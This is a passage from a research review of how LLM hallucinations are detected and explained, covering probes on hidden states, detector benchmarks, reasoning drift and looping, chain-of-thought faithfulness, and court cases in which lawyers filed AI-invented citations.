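References are a useful test of extrinsic hallucination because each has several parts that can be wrong separately. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine models write roughly 108,000 references on computer science topics from memory. They checked each reference against a bibliographic database and, where the result was unclear, with a model that could search the web. Two experts agreed with 93% of the labels in a sample of 200.

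Authors were the hardest part of a reference to get right. When Qwen2.5-32B had to give 15 references at a time, it got the authors right in 13.1% of them, the title in 40.2%, the year in 40.6%, the venue in 38.6% and the DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) in 53.5%. It got the whole reference right in 8.0%. Citation style made no significant difference.

Chen and colleagues then trained a separate probe for each part. The probes had AUROCs of 0.812 to 0.922 on the part they were trained for and 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. The researchers conclude that the model represents errors in each part differently. But names, years and DOIs are different kinds of text, so a probe fitted to the hidden states of names may fail on years even if the model represents errors in both the same way.

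Another reason for caution is that the probe for years worked best at layer 2 of 64, where a hidden state probably still reflects mainly the token itself. The probe may have learned which years are often wrong instead of detecting uncertainty about a particular paper. The researchers also computed the hidden states from finished references, so the results do not show that the error was detectable before the model wrote it.

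Chen and colleagues selected neurons with an elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties and can keep correlated neurons together. They also favoured neurons that were selected repeatedly across resamples. These steps address the instability that Cavus and colleagues found in the original method. In Qwen2.5-32B, strengthening the selected neurons increased citation errors and suppressing them improved accuracy, while switching off random neurons did not. This experiment measured the errors directly, so it is better evidence of a causal role than a change in compliance is.

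### Missing knowledge, unused knowledge and ignored text

The TrapQA experiments used additional factual questions to separate missing knowledge from knowledge that a model fails to use. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), Adi Simhi and co-authors looked for the same difference in hidden states. They first asked a model each question several times in a neutral way, and treated the fact as missing if the model was never right and as known if it was consistently right. They then repeated the known questions in prompts that invited mistakes, for instance after several examples with wrong answers, and the model got some of them wrong.

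Probes could distinguish errors a model made despite knowing the answer from errors caused by missing knowledge, so "hallucination" may be too broad a label for training a detector. The training examples had to be specific to each model, since models differ in which facts they know. However, the prompts provoked the errors by including wrong examples, and a model may fail differently when it makes a mistake spontaneously.

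This distinction affects how to interpret the H-neuron results. Gao and colleagues trained on questions that a model got wrong in all ten attempts, which probably favours cases where the model lacks the fact or has firmly learned a false one. A detector trained on these questions may miss cases in which the model could have answered correctly.

When the prompt includes documents, a model can also rely on stored knowledge instead of the supplied text. *ReDeEP* (2025), by Zhongxiang Sun and co-authors, measures the two influences separately. To estimate the use of the documents, they took the passages to which certain attention heads attended most and compared their hidden states with that of the new token. To estimate the use of stored knowledge, they converted the hidden state into next-token probabilities before and after a feed-forward network and measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon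 divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(q)$$

*H* is the entropy. If the network leaves the probabilities unchanged, the divergence is zero. If it changes the probabilities of "180" and "240" from 80% and 20% to 20% and 80%, the average of the two distributions is 50% for each answer, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each original distribution has an entropy of about 0.72 bits, so the divergence is about 0.28 bits.

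Sun and co-authors found that when models hallucinated, later feed-forward networks tended to affect the output strongly while the models made little use of the documents. Weakening those networks and strengthening the relevant attention heads reduced hallucination in their tests. Rathmayr and colleagues report that ReDeEP's detector reaches an AUROC of 0.824 on Llama 2 13B responses.

The measure of stored knowledge is imperfect because feed-forward networks also process information from the prompt. A network that correctly calculated that 9 boxes at £20 each cost £180 would also change the probabilities a great deal. A high score therefore shows that the network had a large effect, but not that it replaced the record with information from training.

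### Which detectors work

Most papers on detectors use different models, questions and scoring, so their results are hard to compare. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 data sets, using the same responses and labels for each detector. The table shows the AUROC of six of them for Llama-3.1-8B. SAPLMA and PRISM are supervised probes, which learn from labelled examples. CCS uses no labels and looks for a direction that represents truth. Perplexity is high when the model assigns low probability to the words it generates.

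| Detector | Evidence | Questions | Retrieved documents | Summaries | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | Sampled answers | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | Sampled answers and probabilities | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| CCS | Hidden states | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states and labels | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
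| PRISM | Hidden states and labels | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

Detectors that use hidden states were not always better than those that don't. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average AUROC was 0.659 for methods that use internal states, 0.665 for those that use probabilities and 0.661 for those that use only text. Results also depended heavily on the model. On retrieved documents, PRISM's AUROC was 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B but 0.60 for Qwen3-8B.

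Li and colleagues divided each data set into parts for training, tuning and testing, so the strongest detectors, SAPLMA and PRISM, learned from labelled examples of the same task, an advantage perplexity did not have. A developer with no labelled examples should not expect the same performance. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, which cover any incorrect response, including faulty code and wrong sums.

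Some of the weak results may also be too high. Many AUROCs in the main table are only slightly above 0.5, and chance alone should have put some below it, but none are. This may be because the evaluation reverses a detector's scores when they rank responses the wrong way round. Perplexity and another probability-based method also have identical results in four of the eight task groups for Qwen3-8B, which could be a copying error.

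### Signals created by the benchmark

A detector can also score well because of how a test was built. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined 22 methods and found that four of its six data sets put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a method that compared only the wording of the answers had an AUROC of 0.98. A detector that uses hidden states could score well on that data set by picking up the same differences in wording.

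The most convincing evidence comes from repeating the test without the answers in the prompt. The researchers' own probe, DRIFT, compares hidden states between layers and is unrelated to reasoning drift. Its AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own responses. The comparison with the text-only method is weaker evidence, since two detectors can have the same AUROC for different reasons. The formula printed for that method also gives both answers in a pair the same score, so it cannot fully describe how the method separates them.

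On HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat as free of this problem, SAPLMA and DRIFT both scored 0.91, but the text-only method scored 0.77, so wording may still have helped. On RAGTruth, they conclude that every method was close to chance, between 0.43 and 0.57, but their table also includes 0.78 for a method based on variation between hidden states and 0.39 for PRISM.

Their conclusion about RAGTruth also conflicts with other studies. SAPLMA scored 0.46 in *PARALLAX* and 0.78 in *OpenHalDet*, and the probes by Rathmayr and colleagues reached 0.89. The models and procedures differed, but the amount of training data may be an important reason. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth examples, 400 of them for training, while DRIFT had 49,164 inputs per example. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 responses and still needed to restrict their probes to prevent memorisation.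 The near-chance results are therefore weak evidence that RAGTruth hallucinations leave no readable signal.

### Detection by a different model

Probes on hidden states can detect a model's errors without access to that model. Rathmayr and colleagues took hidden states from a separate "observer" model that read the documents, the question and another model's finished response. Four observers, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, reached AUROCs between 0.879 and 0.894 on RAGTruth. These results therefore do not depend on a model's private awareness of its own errors. The method can also check responses from a closed model such as GPT-4, for which the 14-billion-parameter observer scored 0.811.

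The probes depended little on having seen a particular model's writing in training. Leaving out one of the six models that wrote the text changed the scores by at most about 0.02. The probes transferred less reliably to new data, with AUROCs of 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval questions but only 0.643 to 0.704 on HaluEval summaries. The high scores on questions may be partly due to the differences in wording that *PARALLAX* found in that data set.

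Unlike Rathmayr and colleagues, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, also trained a probe on the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. The task was to find the token at which each hallucination began in answers that Mistral-7B had written from documents. They compared the results from Mistral's own hidden states with those from SmolLM2, a model about a quarter of its size. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises the share of flagged tokens that are correct as the detector finds more of the tokens where hallucinations begin. Random guessing would score 0.005.

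| Classifier on the hidden states | Mistral | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Reads the tokens in sequence | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Sequence, with rules for valid labels | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| Sequence, with attention and rules | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT, with rules | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The smaller observer did better with three of the five classifiers, including the best one. But the test contained only 57 starting points and the researchers ran it once, so small differences mean little. Gupta and Buscaldi present the result as preliminary. It suggests that an observer can do about as well as the writer, but not that observers are generally better.

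### Does a model "know" that it is hallucinating?

Observer results weaken one common argument that a model knows when it is hallucinating. A probe on the writing model's hidden states may succeed because the model has processed both the document and an unsupported claim about it, as any capable reader would. That information could be present after the model has written the claim even if it was not available beforehand.

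A better test would probe the writer's hidden state before the unsupported words appear. Rathmayr and colleagues probed their observer models at the last token before the response and got an AUROC of about 0.52, which is close to chance. This is unsurprising, since an observer at that point has not read any of the other model's response. If a probe on the writer did much better at the same position, with the same documents and questions, that would be evidence that the writer's hidden state contained information about the coming error.

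On RAGTruth, an observer model can compare the response with the documents. For extrinsic hallucination, the observer may not have learned the same facts as the model that wrote the response, so the writing model's own hidden states could be more useful. The entity-recognition experiments provide the strongest evidence of a useful signal in those states, because the signal appears at the name, before the answer, and changing it alters whether the model answers. But a signal that a name is familiar doesn't show whether a particular statement is false.

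Rathmayr and colleagues also tested whether the observers could report errors when asked. They asked each one whether any part of the response lacked support, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. AUROCs ranged from 0.418 to 0.728, at least 0.166 below those of the probe, a simple classifier applied to the same model's hidden states. They tried only one wording, which may have suited some models badly, so a better prompt could narrow the gap.

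## Analyses of written reasoning

Reading a reasoning trace, unlike probing hidden states, doesn't require access to a model's internals. Researchers use traces to find where an answer went wrong, and have described at least five patterns that fall under reasoning drift or overlap with it. The table illustrates each pattern with the example of the customer who ordered 12 boxes at £20 each, returned 3 and owes £180.

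| Pattern | What the trace might contain | What an analyst needs to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing on an irrelevant detail | It reaches £180, then calls the total uncertain because the order and the return have different dates | A judgement about what is relevant |
| Early commitment to a wrong path | It begins with 12 × £20 and spends the remaining lines checking that multiplication | Evidence that the later text was unlikely to change the answer |
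| Unresolved uncertainty | It keeps switching between deducting the return and ignoring it, and ends on £240 | A measure of uncertainty throughout the trace |
| Abandoning a correct answer | It states £180, reconsiders and gives £240 | The correct answer |
| Looping | It repeats that the customer returned 3 boxes until it runs out of tokens | Only the text |

A program can count loops and abandoned answers, but identifying the other patterns requires human judgement or inference from statistics. "Drift" is also a poor name for early commitment, because a trace that is wrong from its first line has no correct reasoning to drift from.

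### Labelling drift by hand

Chungkham and colleagues' definition of drift requires a model to backtrack from accurate reasoning, and they also count a focus on unimportant aspects of a claim as a source of drift. They stress that this can happen in short traces as well as long ones. Their example about the 1956 Republican Party platform fits the definition better than the one about money sent to Kenya. The claim is that the platform supported equal pay, the minimum wage and asylum for refugees, among other things. One piece of evidence confirms this, and another quotes the party's 1928 platform. The model first finds that the evidence supports much of the claim, then gives the verdict "conflicting" because some quotations come from earlier years. Nine of ten sampled traces reached this wrong verdict, so self-consistency, which takes the most common answer, also failed.

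To estimate how common drift is, Chungkham and colleagues drew a stratified sample of 100 claims and had GPT-4o-mini label the reasoning about each one as drifting or not. Two graduate volunteers then checked each label independently. Their agreement was 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After corrections, the reasoning was labeled as drifting for about 34% of the sampled claims.

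The paper's introduction applies this figure to the whole QuanTemp data set, but it comes from only 100 claims, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 43% from sampling error alone. GPT-4o-mini's labels were right 69% of the time, and labelling every trace as free of drift would have been right about 66% of the time, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the volunteers' judgements. The volunteers saw a proposed label before giving their own view, which may have influenced them.

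As a remedy, Chungkham and colleagues trained a second model, a verifier, to choose the best of ten traces. With Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average F1 score over the three possible verdicts from 44.8 to 53.2, compared with 46.2 for a majority vote. A perfect choice among the ten traces would have scored 72.9, so the correct verdict was often available, though ten varied guesses among three verdicts will often include the correct one by luck. The verifier was trained on traces labelled for correct verdicts, not for drift, so the higher score shows that it can select better verdicts. The evidence that it reduces drift consists of a few examples.

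### Early commitment and lasting uncertainty

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, use statistics instead of human labels to distinguish early commitment to a wrong path from uncertainty that lasts throughout a reasoning trace. They reason that if a model commits early, its uncertainty near the start should predict the failure best, and later tokens should only add noise. If it never commits, each additional token should improve the prediction.

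They tested models ranging from Qwen3.5-2B to Gemini 2.5 Pro on mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes one trace for each question, and the researchers record the probabilities of the likeliest tokens at each position.
2. From the first 128 tokens, they compute five measures of uncertainty: output entropy, the gap between the two highest probabilities, the negative logarithm of the highest probability, the number of tokens needed to reach a total probability of 90%, and the share of tokens nearly tied with the top one. The mean and maximum of each measure give ten numbers.
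3. A logistic regression uses these numbers to predict whether the final answer is wrong. The researchers score it only on questions that it did not see in training.
4. They repeat this for the first 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and for the full trace.

The score is the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), for which random guessing gives a value equal to the share of wrong answers. For a window of *T* tokens, the quantity of interest is

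$$\Delta(T) = \text{PR-AUC}(T) - \text{PR-AUC}(\text{full trace})$$

A positive value means the first *T* tokens predict failure better than the whole trace does. Thoria and colleagues call the best such window the commitment point. The table shows Δ for their clearest example of each type.

| Tokens used | Gemma4-31B on programming (committed) | Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics (persistent) |
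|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.045 | −0.060 |
| 256 | +0.056 | −0.021 |
| 400 | +0.010 | −0.024 |
| 512 | +0.007 | −0.027 |
| 1,024 | 0.000 | −0.014 |
| 2,048 | 0.000 | −0.005 |

They examined 23 configurations, most of which pair a single model with a single data set. They classified 14 as committed and nine as persistent, and report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. For 11 of the 14 committed configurations, the 95% confidence interval for Δ includes zero, so the early window may have no real advantage. The average advantage over all 14, weighted toward the more precise estimates, is 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be too high, because Thoria and colleagues chose the best window and measured its advantage on the same questions. With several windows to choose from, the largest difference will often be positive by chance. Choosing the window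 on half of the questions and measuring its advantage on the other half would remove this bias.

The sign test adds almost no evidence. A configuration had to have a positive Δ to count as committed, so all 14 committed configurations were certain to have one, yet the reported p-value of 0.00006 is the probability of getting 14 heads in 14 fair coin flips. Six of the nine persistent configurations had the negative Δ that their definition requires, and nine fair coin flips would give at least six heads about 25% of the time. The total of 20 out of 23 therefore includes 14 guaranteed successes.

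Some of the classifications also look arbitrary. For Qwen3.5-2B, the best early window beat the full trace by 0.005 on school mathematics, which is classified as committed, and by 0.008 on programming, which is classified as persistent. Four of the 23 configurations come from one model on one data set, split by difficulty. The published PR-AUC values for three of these four are identical, probably because of a copying error.

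The framework also predicts that when a model has committed to a wrong path, its samples should agree on the same wrong answer, so uncertainty within a single trace should help most in that case. Thoria and colleagues tested this on 198 graduate science questions, with 15 samples per question. Agreement between samples (self-consistency) had a PR-AUC of about 0.78 alone, compared with about 0.42 for uncertainty alone. Adding uncertainty to agreement raised PR-AUC by 0.026 for the committed model and by 0.035 and 0.045 for the two persistent ones. The committed model therefore gained the least, contrary to the prediction, but the data set is small and none of the three gains is clearly above zero.

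Finally, a commitment point describes a whole data set and does not locate the error in a particular trace. To show commitment directly, an experimenter could cut a trace at token 256 and sample many continuations. If nearly all of them reached the same wrong answer, the model would in effect have committed by then. Thoria and colleagues cite two studies closer to this design. Bigelow and co-authors (2025) resampled traces and found that a few "forking" tokens matter much more than others. Zur and co-authors (2025) changed models' internal activations and found that the changes had the most effect before commitment. These studies are better evidence of early commitment than the small differences in PR-AUC.

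### Correct answers that the model abandons

A trace that reaches the right answer and then leaves it gives much clearer evidence of drift. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, call this answer drift. A program extracts every answer that the trace commits to along the way, for instance after the words "the answer is". If these answers are $\hat{a}_1, \dots, \hat{a}_K$ and the correct one is $a^*$, the trace drifts when

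$$\hat{a}_K \ne a^* \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{a}_i = a^* \text{ for some } i < K$$

Traces that give £180 and then £240, or £240, £180 and £240, meet this definition. A trace that gives £240 and then £180 does not, because it has corrected itself. The definition works best when a correct guess is unlikely, as in contest problems with many possible answers. With only three possible verdicts, as in the fact-checking study, an uncertain model may give the right one along the way by chance.

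Counting abandoned answers does not show whether reconsidering does more harm than good. Suppose that 60 of 100 traces first reach a correct answer and 40 a wrong one. If further reasoning makes 6 of the 60 wrong and corrects 10 of the 40, the final score rises from 60 to 64 even though 6% of the traces drift.

Lee and colleagues also looked for signs of error in the text of 960 traces by a Nemotron model with 4 billion parameters. The model was solving problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Accuracy fell steadily as traces grew longer. Among traces of similar length, the model recomputed the same numbers more often in the wrong ones. In the shortest fifth of traces, it did this 14.6 times per 100 words in wrong traces and 4.9 times in correct ones. Hedging phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" appeared about equally often in wrong and correct traces,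 so they are a poor indicator of error.

These comparisons control for length but not for difficulty, and a hard problem may cause both the repeated calculation and the wrong answer. A stronger test would compare right and wrong traces within the same problem, which Lee and colleagues could do because they had 32 traces for each problem.

Their training method, DASH, provides some evidence that drift causes errors. It builds on GRPO, the standard method, which gives every token in a trace the same credit based on whether the final answer is right. DASH divides the trace at each intermediate answer, then rewards the parts that lead to a correct answer and penalises those that lead to a wrong one. Compared with GRPO, DASH raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests by 0.5 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 1.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.1 points for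 a 14-billion-parameter model.

Lee and colleagues state that AIME 2025 had the highest rate of changes from correct to wrong answers, but when they added DASH to a stronger version of GRPO, accuracy on that test fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. The results therefore do not show that DASH helps most where drift is worst. They nevertheless conclude that DASH achieved the best AIME 2025 accuracy, which their results table contradicts.

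*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou et al., 2026) studies cases in which a model changes a correct answer to a wrong one. According to Lee and colleagues, the paper found that in over 67% of these cases, the model explicitly reconsidered before abandoning its approach. Interpreting this figure also requires knowing how often reconsideration comes before a successful correction.

### Whether longer reasoning inflates confidence

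A model might also become more confident in a wrong answer as it reasons longer, because each step adds text that agrees with the earlier ones. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, claim to observe this in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model 47 trick questions with four instructions, ranging from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work, and then had it rate its confidence from 0 to 1.

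Their figures, however, show that the model's overconfidence, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, fell by about half with more reasoning. With no reasoning, the model was right 46.1% of the time and its average confidence was about 95%. With the most reasoning, it was right 73.9% of the time and its average confidence was about 98%.

The claim of worsening calibration depends on a different measure, expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. For groups of $n_m$ answers out of *N*,

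$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\left|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\right| \;\ge\; \left|\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\left(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\right)\right|$$

The right-hand side is the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE can never be smaller than that gap. Without reasoning, the reported gap is 0.493 and the reported ECE is 0.044, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

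Only 574 of 1,368 responses contained a usable answer and confidence value, and the model may have omitted the confidence value more often when its confidence was low. Hiremath and Hiremath also tested a model with 70 billion parameters, but only without reasoning. The study therefore gives no good evidence that longer reasoning inflates a model's confidence at any model size.

### How often models loop

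Looping is easier to measure than the other patterns because detecting it requires neither human labels nor a known correct answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) count a response as looping if it contains the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. They gave AIME problems to open reasoning models at six temperatures from 0 to 1 and sampled 20 responses for each combination of problem, model and temperature.

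Every model looped at low temperature, and higher temperatures reduced looping. The next table shows three comparisons at low temperature. Some of the models are students, trained on traces written by a larger teacher model.

| Comparison | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B and 32B | 76% and 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher, QwQ-32B | 30% and 4% |
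| OpenThinker3-1.5B on the hardest and the easiest problems | 51% and 13% |

Pipis and colleagues argue that if a student learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly, it would loop no more than the teacher, so they attribute much of the looping to errors in learning. But this teacher is about 20 times the size of the student, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of poor imitation from those of low capacity, which can itself cause poor imitation.

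Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about size in *Circular Reasoning*. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. They distinguish numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. Statement loops appeared in at most 3% of responses from base and instruction-tuned models, but in 45% of responses from one reasoning model. Closed models looped less. When using reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped in about 5% of responses, and these loops were almost always numerical.

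Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size, but their results suggest that the link depends on the type of loop.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.86% | 10.43% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.99% | 5.43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.43% | 4.29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.14% | 44.86% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.14% | 37.14% |
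| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.00% | 36.00% |

Larger models had fewer statement loops in both families, which agrees with Pipis and colleagues. Numerical loops became more common with size in the Qwen3 family, so combining the two types obscures the decline in statement loops. Calculations to hundreds of digits may produce a kind of loop that contest problems rarely cause.

### Why a loop begins

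Pipis and colleagues explain how an error in learning could start a loop. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the right next step with probability 0.7 and restates a known fact with probability 0.3. Restating is easy to learn. The right step varies from problem to problem, and the student cannot tell it apart from four other plausible steps. The best such a student can do in training is to spread the 0.7 evenly over all five:

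$$P(\text{restate}) = 0.3, \qquad P(\text{each of the five steps}) = \frac{0.7}{5} = 0.14$$

With greedy decoding, the teacher therefore moves forward and the student restates the fact. The student then faces almost the same choice and restates the fact again. Sampling at a temperature of 1 breaks the loop, but the student still takes the right step only 14% of the time. If every other choice leads back to the same point, the student needs about seven attempts on average, compared with 1.4 for the teacher. This is consistent with the OpenThinker students' responses, which remained much longer than their teacher's at high temperature even after looping had largely disappeared.

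Small transformers behaved this way when Pipis and colleagues trained them to find a path through a graph with five branches, only one of which leads to the goal. A real proof has no fixed list of options, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can produce loops, but not how often it does so in practice.

One test on a real trace supports the account. OpenThinker3-1.5B was solving a problem about arranging letters into two-letter words when it got stuck repeating how a word is formed. Pipis and colleagues gave the teacher the text up to just before the final loop and had it continue, also with greedy decoding. The teacher made substantial progress without looping, so the text alone did not force the loop, and the difference must lie in the models.

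In a second trace, the model made a mistake while applying a rule for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. Pipis and colleagues attribute this to errors that are correlated over time. When several next steps are almost equally good, a small error in learning biases the model towards one of them, so it makes the same choice whenever it reaches a similar point. This resembles self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make new ones more likely, but here the bias can cause the same error again without any influence from the earlier text.

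### What happens inside a loop

Duan and colleagues studied how loops develop in a model's hidden states, mainly using a distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. They averaged the final-layer hidden states of each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters of similar content. Before the model began to repeat itself word for word, its sentences were already cycling through the same few clusters, repeating the same meaning in different words.

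Once exact repetition began, output entropy fell towards zero. The hidden states of the same token in successive cycles became almost identical. Duan and colleagues call this "state collapse", but it differs from rank collapse, in which the vectors of different tokens in one text become alike. The similarity between cycles is partly expected, since a model that reads nearly the same recent text should produce similar hidden states.

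They used the earlier shift as a warning. A linear classifier gives each sentence a score $x_i$, which is higher when the hidden state resembles those inside loops, and a running total adds up the excess over a normal level *r*:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

With *r* = 0.2 and scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, the total goes from 0 to 0.3 to 0.7. The method raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences, so a single odd sentence does not trigger it. Across eight models, the method caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before exact repetition began, on average 36 to 51 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal traces. For the model with the fewest false alarms, if 50 of 1,000 traces would loop, the method would catch 37 of them and wrongly flag 228 normal traces.

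According to Duan and colleagues, statement loops start when the model reaches an impasse, where it can neither solve the problem nor stop. Just before a loop, words such as "But" and "Wait" became more frequent and received a larger share of attention. They treat this attention as a cause of the loop, but a word that appears more often will usually receive more attention in total.

They attribute persistent loops to a "V-shaped" attention pattern, in which most attention goes to the attention sink at the start and to the most recent tokens. When the recent text is repetitive, the model attends mostly to the repetition and assigns a higher probability to continuing it. He et al. had linked looping in a long diary to falling attention to the prompt, which could occur alongside rising attention to the repeated text. Neither study shows that attention sustains the loop. Testing this would require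 reducing attention to the repeated text during a loop and checking whether the model stops repeating.

The two explanations of looping are largely compatible. The impasse that Duan and colleagues describe may be a step that the model has not learned to take, and Pipis and colleagues also report that a model becomes more confident in continuing a repetition as it repeats. The graph experiment and the teacher model's continuation give the learning account better causal support, but this account mainly concerns how loops begin. The teacher model took over before the final loop. If it also stopped repeating when given a text that already contained ten repetitions, repetitive context alone could not explain why the student model keeps looping.

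### Whether the trace reflects the computation

The studies that do not examine hidden states or attention infer reasoning failures from the model's written output or its token probabilities. These inferences can be wrong because a model may reach its answer in a way that the trace does not describe. Thoria and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claims to structure in the visible trace.

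In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana and co-authors probed the internal activations of large reasoning models and could read off the final answer well before the model stated it. A model may therefore have largely settled on an answer while its written reasoning still seems to weigh several options. In that case, some of the apparent uncertainty in the text after that point would not affect the answer.

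As with other probes, the model may not use the information that the probe reads. An early reading may also be a first guess that the model then tests in its written steps. If the probe reads £240 near the start and the model's final answer is £180, the reasoning may have changed the answer.

Ye and co-authors (2026) tested influence more directly in *Mechanistic evidence for faithfulness decay in chain-of-thought reasoning* by corrupting individual steps and measuring the effect on the final answer. Thoria and colleagues report that this revealed a "reasoning horizon" at 70–85% of the length of the trace. If steps beyond the horizon have little influence, as the title of Ye and co-authors' paper suggests, an error there may be harmless, and a correct step there may not correct a wrong answer. But corrupting a step can also have no effect because the same information appears elsewhere in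 the trace, so a lack of effect does not prove that the model didn't use the original step.

These doubts affect the five patterns differently. Looping is a failure of the text itself, whatever the model computes internally. An abandoned answer is also visible in the text, but the words before the change, such as "wait, that can't be right", may not have caused it. The doubts apply most to claims about early commitment and uncertainty, because those claims describe the model's decision as well as its writing.

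Two tests could help explain the wrong bill. In a trace that correctly continues from 12 − 3 = 9, an experimenter could replace the 9 with an 8 and let the model continue. An answer of £160 would show that the written number influences the total, while £180 would suggest that the model recalculated the number or that the answer was already determined. In a trace that ends at £240, the experimenter could cut the text just before the model multiplies by 12 and sample 100 continuations. If 95 of them gave £240, the error was already nearly certain at that point, even though every written line was still correct. If only five did, the model could still easily have reached the right answer, and this trace went wrong at the multiplication.

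## Failures reported in deployed systems

Replacing a number in a trace or sampling 100 continuations requires control over the model. When a chatbot or coding agent fails in ordinary use, outsiders have only its output, sometimes a log of the session, and perhaps a later explanation from the provider. This evidence can confirm a hallucination but seldom reveals its cause. In several well-known incidents, the fault was in the software that runs the model.

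### Precedents that did not exist

Invented court decisions are unusually well-documented hallucinations, because courts publish their rulings and anyone can check whether a cited case exists. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, describes the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*. The airline had asked a federal court in New York to dismiss a personal injury claim. The claimant's lawyers had limited access to federal case law through their research subscription, so they used ChatGPT to find precedents. Their submission cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", complete with quotations and citations of other cases.

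When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted purported copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false citations. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

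The invented opinions were almost certainly extrinsic hallucinations, but the filing isn't enough to determine why ChatGPT produced them. The model may not have stored a suitable case, or it may have stored one and failed to retrieve it.

A more recent case shows that even the type of hallucination can be unclear. In a trademark dispute that the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes in *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief did not exist. The lawyer said he had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review, without checking the citations himself. If a reviewing model replaced a correct citation with a false one, the hallucination was intrinsic, because the correct citation was in its prompt. If it added a case from memory, the hallucination was extrinsic, but the finished brief would look the same. The judge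 entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $40,000 in fees and costs.

### What the case count can measure

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started his database of court cases involving hallucinated material in April 2025. MPR News (2025) reported 206 cases that July, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 by late November 2026. Charlotin normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, but he also includes some decisions in which a party's use of AI was alleged but not confirmed.

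The database is therefore good evidence that the material was false, but weaker evidence that a language model produced it. National Magazine (2026) reports that Canadian courts and tribunals flagged 249 fictitious citations in 138 decisions between January 2024 and mid-April 2026, and that they found or presumed AI was responsible in 74% of those decisions. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026) warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a case's inclusion in his collection does not establish that anyone used AI.

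Neither collection can give a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. If courts noticed half of the filings that contained an invented case, the database would gain 50 cases whether 1% of 10,000 AI-assisted filings contained one or 0.1% of 100,000 did. A controlled test avoids this problem by counting every answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites one by Varun Magesh and co-authors, in which legal research tools that retrieve documents hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

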